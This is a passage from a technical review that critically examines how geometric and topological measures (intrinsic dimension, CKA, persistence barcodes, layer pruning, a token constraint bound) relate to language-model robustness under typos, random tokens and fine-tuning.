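Repeated tokens could produce this pattern even if the model's later computations contributed nothing to it. If 100 tokens have an average log ratio of 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20. If two of them then become near-duplicates, a thousand times closer to each other than to any other token, each contributes log 1,000, about 6.9, and the estimate drops to 5.3. Near-duplicates are likely in misspelled text because it breaks into short fragments that keep recurring, and in early layers a hidden state still resembles its token's embedding. Random tokens rarely repeat, and they replace common words such as "the" that do. Chan and colleagues measured dimension only from the first layer onwards. Running the same estimate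 on the embeddings would show how much of the difference existed before the first layer.

The comparison between model families also gives little support for using geometry to measure robustness. With 30% random tokens, the loss rose by about 0.86 less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but intrinsic dimension changed more in GPT-2. Chan and colleagues warn that the losses of models with different tokenizers may not be comparable. Qwen's vocabulary is about three times as large, so a random token from it is harder to predict, which could explain part of the gap in loss.

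### Comparing hidden states row by row

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks a different question, namely whether the same tokens keep the same relations to one another. Put the clean hidden states in a table A with one row per token, put the perturbed ones in a table B, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if B is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of A. If each hidden state were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two columns.

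A changed token count can lower CKA even when every surviving token keeps its value. Suppose four tokens have the values 0, 3, 0 and 0. A typo adds a token with the value 0 at the start, and trimming the text to four tokens leaves 0, 0, 3 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is −1/3, and CKA falls from 1 to 0.11. A barcode of these four numbers would not change.

Chan and colleagues found the lowest CKA for random characters and typos and a comparatively high CKA for shuffling, which keeps the number of tokens the same. They do not attribute the low values to changes in representation alone.

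Their comparison of the HotFlip attack with random tokens at the same positions avoids this problem. At a rate of 30%, the attack gave GPT-2 a loss of 11.03, compared with 8.52 for the random tokens, and an output divergence of 0.64, compared with 0.57. CKA was lower and intrinsic dimension rose more. The attack selects tokens that raise the loss, so the gap in loss is by design, but the other three differences are not. In this case, the larger change in output came with a larger change in internal geometry. However, this is one comparison in one small model. It shows that more damaging edits move the geometry more on average, but it does not show that a larger movement predicts a changed answer for a given passage.

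### Heads that change and heads that matter

Chan and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran GPT-2 on a perturbed passage, replaced one attention head's output with its output for the clean passage, and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. For example, if the loss is 3.9 on clean text, 8.6 on perturbed text and 8.1 after patching, then patching that head reversed 0.5 of the 4.7-point increase, or about 11%.

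They compared this recovery with each head's induction and copying scores. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Copying heads raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. They also compared the scores with the change in each head's attention entropy, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention. With 30% random tokens, the induction score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in entropy and −0.15 with the recovery of the loss. For the copying score, these correlations were 0.13 and 0.74. The copying score's correlation with the recovery was still about 0.73 when they averaged the observations for each head and controlled for its layer and the size of its weights.

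So the type of head whose attention spread out most was not the type whose repair helped most. This evidence is indirect, since Chan and colleagues did not correlate entropy change with recovery head by head, but it is still a reason not to treat a large change in an attention map as a large effect on the model. An attention map shows which positions a head attends to. The head's contribution to the hidden state also depends on other matrices, which the attention graphs in earlier sections leave out.

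### Clouds of answers

Symonov, Palagin and Symonov, in *Geometric and Topological Structure of LLM Responses under Prompt Variations*, studied the shape of a model's answers instead of its hidden states. They turned the answers to many versions of a request into vectors and computed a barcode for each cloud of vectors. Some versions reworded the request, and others restructured it, for example by changing the order of the instructions. As a control, they repeated the same request with random sampling turned off.

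Their stability score is

S = exp(−λ₁F − λ₂N − λ₃C)

where F is the share of total H0 length outside the longest bar, N is the share of all bars shorter than a threshold, and C is the total length of the loops divided by the total length of the H0 bars. The three λ values are positive weights. A score near 1 is supposed to indicate a stable model.

The middle term can work against that aim. Ten nearly identical answers produce nine finite H0 bars, all short, which pushes N towards its maximum and lowers the score. Ten widely scattered answers may have no short bars, which would make N 0. The other two terms are ratios and stay the same when all distances shrink by the same factor, if one excludes the infinite bar.

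| Request | Version | Mean cosine distance | H0 components above threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Repeated | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Factual | Reworded | 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.21 |
| Factual | Restructured | 0.05 | 7.0 | 0.22 |
| Logical | Repeated | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Logical | Reworded | 0.13 | 7.5 | 0.21 |
| Logical | Restructured | 0.11 | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| Instructions | Repeated | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.29 |
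| Instructions | Reworded | 0.12 | 6.5 | 0.23 |
| Instructions | Restructured | 0.17 | 9.0 | 0.18 |

Measured by average distance, reworded logical requests spread the answers about four times as far as reworded factual ones, but the topological score was 0.21 for both.

Symonov and colleagues conclude that rewording mainly affects the geometry of the answers, while restructuring splits the cloud into separate components. The table supports this for instructions. For factual requests, restructuring gave slightly fewer components than rewording, and for logical requests it gave a smaller average distance.

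These differences probably rest on very few observations. The study does not state its sample size or name the model, but the standard deviations of the component counts are all 0, 0.707, 1.414 or 2.121. Two whole numbers that differ by 0, 1, 2 or 3 give exactly these values, so each average may cover only two clouds. The study also does not say whether any answer was correct, and a model would look stable if it repeated the same mistake and unstable if it gave the right answer in several styles. Since the clouds contain only outputs, the results can't show whether anything inside the model changed with them.

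### Barcodes that moved while refusals stayed rare

Malhotra and colleagues did measure both sides, but they varied the model's training and not its input, and an input perturbation might act differently.

One study trained TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B on answers that people had preferred for being helpful, harmless or both. The most detailed runs saved a checkpoint every five training steps. For each checkpoint, the study computed the H1 barcode of the last token's hidden states across 250 prompts, then measured its 2-Wasserstein distance from the previous checkpoint's barcode. This distance peaked within about the first 20 steps and then declined.

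Refusals of harmful requests stayed rare in TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral. In Phi-3, the only one of the four already trained to follow instructions, the refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40%, depending on the training data. Barcodes changed in all four models, so a change in the barcode did not distinguish Phi-3, the only model whose behaviour visibly changed, from the other three.

But the refusal rate was a coarse measure. It came from 60 prompts, so the rate of 2 to 3% in the other three models means one or two refusals. If the true rate had doubled from 2.5% to 5%, there would still have been a 42% chance of seeing two refusals or fewer. Changes in the next-token probabilities, a finer measure, had an early peak much like that of the barcodes. Across nine runs in three models, the barcode peaked five steps before the probabilities in five runs and at the same step in four. Five steps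 was the smallest detectable lead. The timing is therefore consistent with geometry and output changing together, and most of the apparent gap between them came from using the refusal rate to measure behaviour.

Malhotra and colleagues ran more controls than most studies of this kind. They generated random clouds from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same number of points and dimensions as the real ones. These clouds have no underlying structure, but each produced about 238 loops and had an H0 entropy of about 5.07. The maximum entropy for a barcode of 160 points, which has 159 finite bars, is log 159, also about 5.07, so the bars were almost equally long. Hundreds of loops or a high entropy can therefore come from noise in a high-dimensional space. The real clouds had similar entropies after training, so Malhotra and colleagues relied on the whole list of 41 statistics. But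 one of their main findings, that training simplified the clouds of the three base models and enriched those of Phi-3, describes changes in H0 entropy alone.

They also shuffled the order of the saved models and recomputed the barcode distances. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the true order had significantly more of its movement in the first third of training than the shuffled orders did. This rules out the total amount of barcode movement alone as the explanation for the early peak.

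Simpler statistics (the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean pairwise distance) showed the same early burst, then dropped back quickly, while the barcode distance stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that barcodes record a continuing reorganisation that the simpler statistics miss. The higher barcode distance could also be noise, because a Wasserstein distance adds up the small shifts of a few hundred loops without any cancelling, whereas random movements in different directions largely cancel in an average. Computing the barcode distance between two samples from the same saved model would measure the noise floor.

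These samples also overlap. Each cloud of 250 points supplied 64 subsamples of 160, and two such subsamples share about 102 points. Malhotra and colleagues show that treating the subsamples as independent makes differences look far more significant than they are, so they averaged each cloud's subsamples and counted the cloud once. They also repeated the early part of training with three random seeds in three models. The largest movement of the barcodes was about the same in the helpful, harmless and mixed runs, with p-values from 0.92 to 0.998. Differences between the types of training appeared later, but for that stage each type had only one run per model, too few for a significance test.

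### Removing the quiet layers

If shape matters to the output, layers that hardly change the shape should be dispensable. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this with zigzag persistence in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*. In each layer of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia 6.9B, they linked each prompt's last hidden state to its nearest neighbours and filled in triangles and larger groups wherever all the links were present. To connect adjacent layers, they kept only the links and filled groups that both shared, whereas HalluZig uses the union.

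Suppose prompts P, Q, R and S form a ring in layer 10, with links PQ, QR, RS and SP and no diagonals. The loop survives if layer 11 has the same four links, and dies if SP is gone. If 30 of the 40 loops in layer 10 survive to layer 12, the inter-layer persistence is 0.75. High values mean prompts mostly keep their neighbours.

This construction, unlike an ordinary barcode, records which point belongs to which prompt, so it would also suit input perturbations. Each edited prompt has a clean counterpart, so one could link the clean and perturbed versions of a layer in the same way.

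Gardinazzi and colleagues describe four phases. Prompts change neighbours rapidly in early layers, keep them in the middle layers, go through a period of refinement, and then rearrange again before the output. The researchers used the persistence measure to choose which layers to remove, and report that the pruned models performed about as well as those pruned by leading methods.

*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to models that take images as well as text, using one point per token. With about half of the language component removed (50% sparsity), LLaVA-NeXT kept 91.6% of its performance, compared with 90.9% under the best rival method. The 91.6% figure may be too low, because averaging the seven published benchmark ratios reproduces the rival's 90.9% but gives 94.7% for this method.

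Pruning experiments intervene on the model and measure the effect on performance, which most topological studies do not do. The results support the idea that a layer contributes little to benchmark performance if tokens or prompts keep the same neighbours as they pass through it. It is less clear that topology is needed to find those layers, since methods that just compare a layer's input with its output do nearly as well. These tests also do not use perturbed inputs. A layer that changes little on clean text might help correct misspelled words, so a model pruned of that layer could keep its clean score but lose robustness. Testing the full and pruned models on text with typos would show whether this happens.

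### How far the last hidden state can move

Barcodes leave out the step from hidden state to answer, which is why shifting a whole cloud can change its labels without changing its barcode. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, include that step. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the last hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a tolerance ε. Each token i in the vocabulary has an output vector wᵢ and a probability oᵢ, and μ is the average of the output vectors weighted by these probabilities. The bound is

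δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

Liu and colleagues set ε to 1. With that value and a vocabulary of two tokens whose output vectors are 1 unit apart, δ is 7.9 when the model gives the first token a probability of 0.9, and 71 when the probability is 0.99.

The name "bound" is misleading at this tolerance, because the formula assumes that the probabilities change linearly with the hidden state. In the example, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of log 9, about 2.2, between the two tokens' scores. Moving the hidden state 2.2 units in the worst direction makes the tokens equally likely, and moving it any further changes the prediction, although 2.2 is well below the supposed limit of 7.9. The exact distance to the nearest change of prediction is the smallest value, across all rival tokens, of the rival's score gap to the top token divided by the distance between their output vectors.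 δ is better understood as a measure of local sensitivity, useful for comparing prompts.

δ can also be high when the next token is very uncertain. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely and each output vector lies 1 unit from the average, δ is about 32, four times the value for the 90% prediction. On 309 varied prompts, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, δ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens. It followed the gap between the top two scores only on prompts that produced confident predictions, with a correlation of 0.62.

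Liu and colleagues give an example of stability without reliability. In a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and has earned $60 from trimming 12 trees. The task is to find the average number of branches per tree, which is 20. With a suitable prompt, Llama 3.1 8B always answered correctly, and δ was 8.2. When they added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, accuracy fell to 0% and δ rose to 47. With no worked examples and an instruction to use algebra, accuracy was also 0%, and δ was 49,450.

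This is only one question, but its relation between internal stability and correctness is the reverse of what one would expect. Part of the reason is that Liu and colleagues computed δ just before the model wrote its final number, after it had finished its reasoning. At that point, a high δ may only mean that the model is certain to write the number its reasoning produced. The mistake happened earlier, so a measurement at the last step can't detect it.

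Some evidence suggests that δ is useful for choosing prompts. Liu and colleagues compared prompts selected for both accuracy and high δ with prompts selected for low perplexity, a measure based on the loss. Average accuracy was almost the same (72% and 70%), but the lowest accuracy under small perturbations was 65% for the high-δ prompts and 40% for the low-perplexity prompts. They do not report a sample size for this comparison. A larger table of similar gains is labelled "illustrative of observed trends", so its figures may not be measurements.

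### What a convincing test needs

A better experiment would begin with prompts that the model answers correctly, as Tsuji and colleagues did with dictionary definitions. Researchers would write several edited versions of each prompt, all with the same number of tokens, and record which edits made the answer wrong. They would then compare harmful edits with harmless ones to the same prompt. Neither length nor task could explain a difference in shape between the two groups, and the experiment would test what users care about, which is whether changes in shape track wrong answers.

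Each edited prompt would need its own score. A perfect result on clouds of thousands of inputs, such as the one Fay and colleagues obtained, does not show that any single input is recognisable. One way to score a prompt from a barcode is to add it to a fixed reference cloud and measure how the barcode changes. For H0, this usually adds little to nearest-neighbour distance, because the new bar's length is exactly the distance from the added point to its nearest neighbour unless the point bridges parts of the cloud. Loops might add more, but a single point typically affects only a few of them.

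The baselines should therefore include nearest-neighbour distance, along with the distance the hidden state moved, the model's probability for its answer and the type of edit. The test is whether adding the topological score to these baselines improves predictions on tasks that were not used to choose the layer, the heads or the statistic.

The number of errors limits the precision of the result. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.07, which is too wide to separate most of the methods compared so far. At the error rates Tsuji and colleagues found for a single typo, collecting 100 errors would take about 700 edited prompts for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 2,000 for the largest. Reducing the margin to ±0.02 would take roughly ten times as many prompts, which is still feasible for models of this size.

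A change in shape might predict a change in output without causing it. To test whether shape affects the answer, researchers would have to change the shape and leave other things alone. Activation patching does not do this, because putting back the clean hidden states restores everything about them. Researchers could instead rotate the whole clean cloud before putting it back, which would preserve the barcode but change the direction of each state. The model would probably produce nonsense, since its later layers depend on information being in particular directions. If it did, that would show that restoring the shape is not enough to restore the answer.

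A more informative test would slightly move the middle-layer hidden states of prompts the model answers correctly. Researchers would move the states by equal distances in two ways, one that preserves all the distances between them and one that changes the barcode as much as possible. If the second made clearly more answers wrong than the first, across many random choices of direction, that would be some evidence that the shape itself matters.
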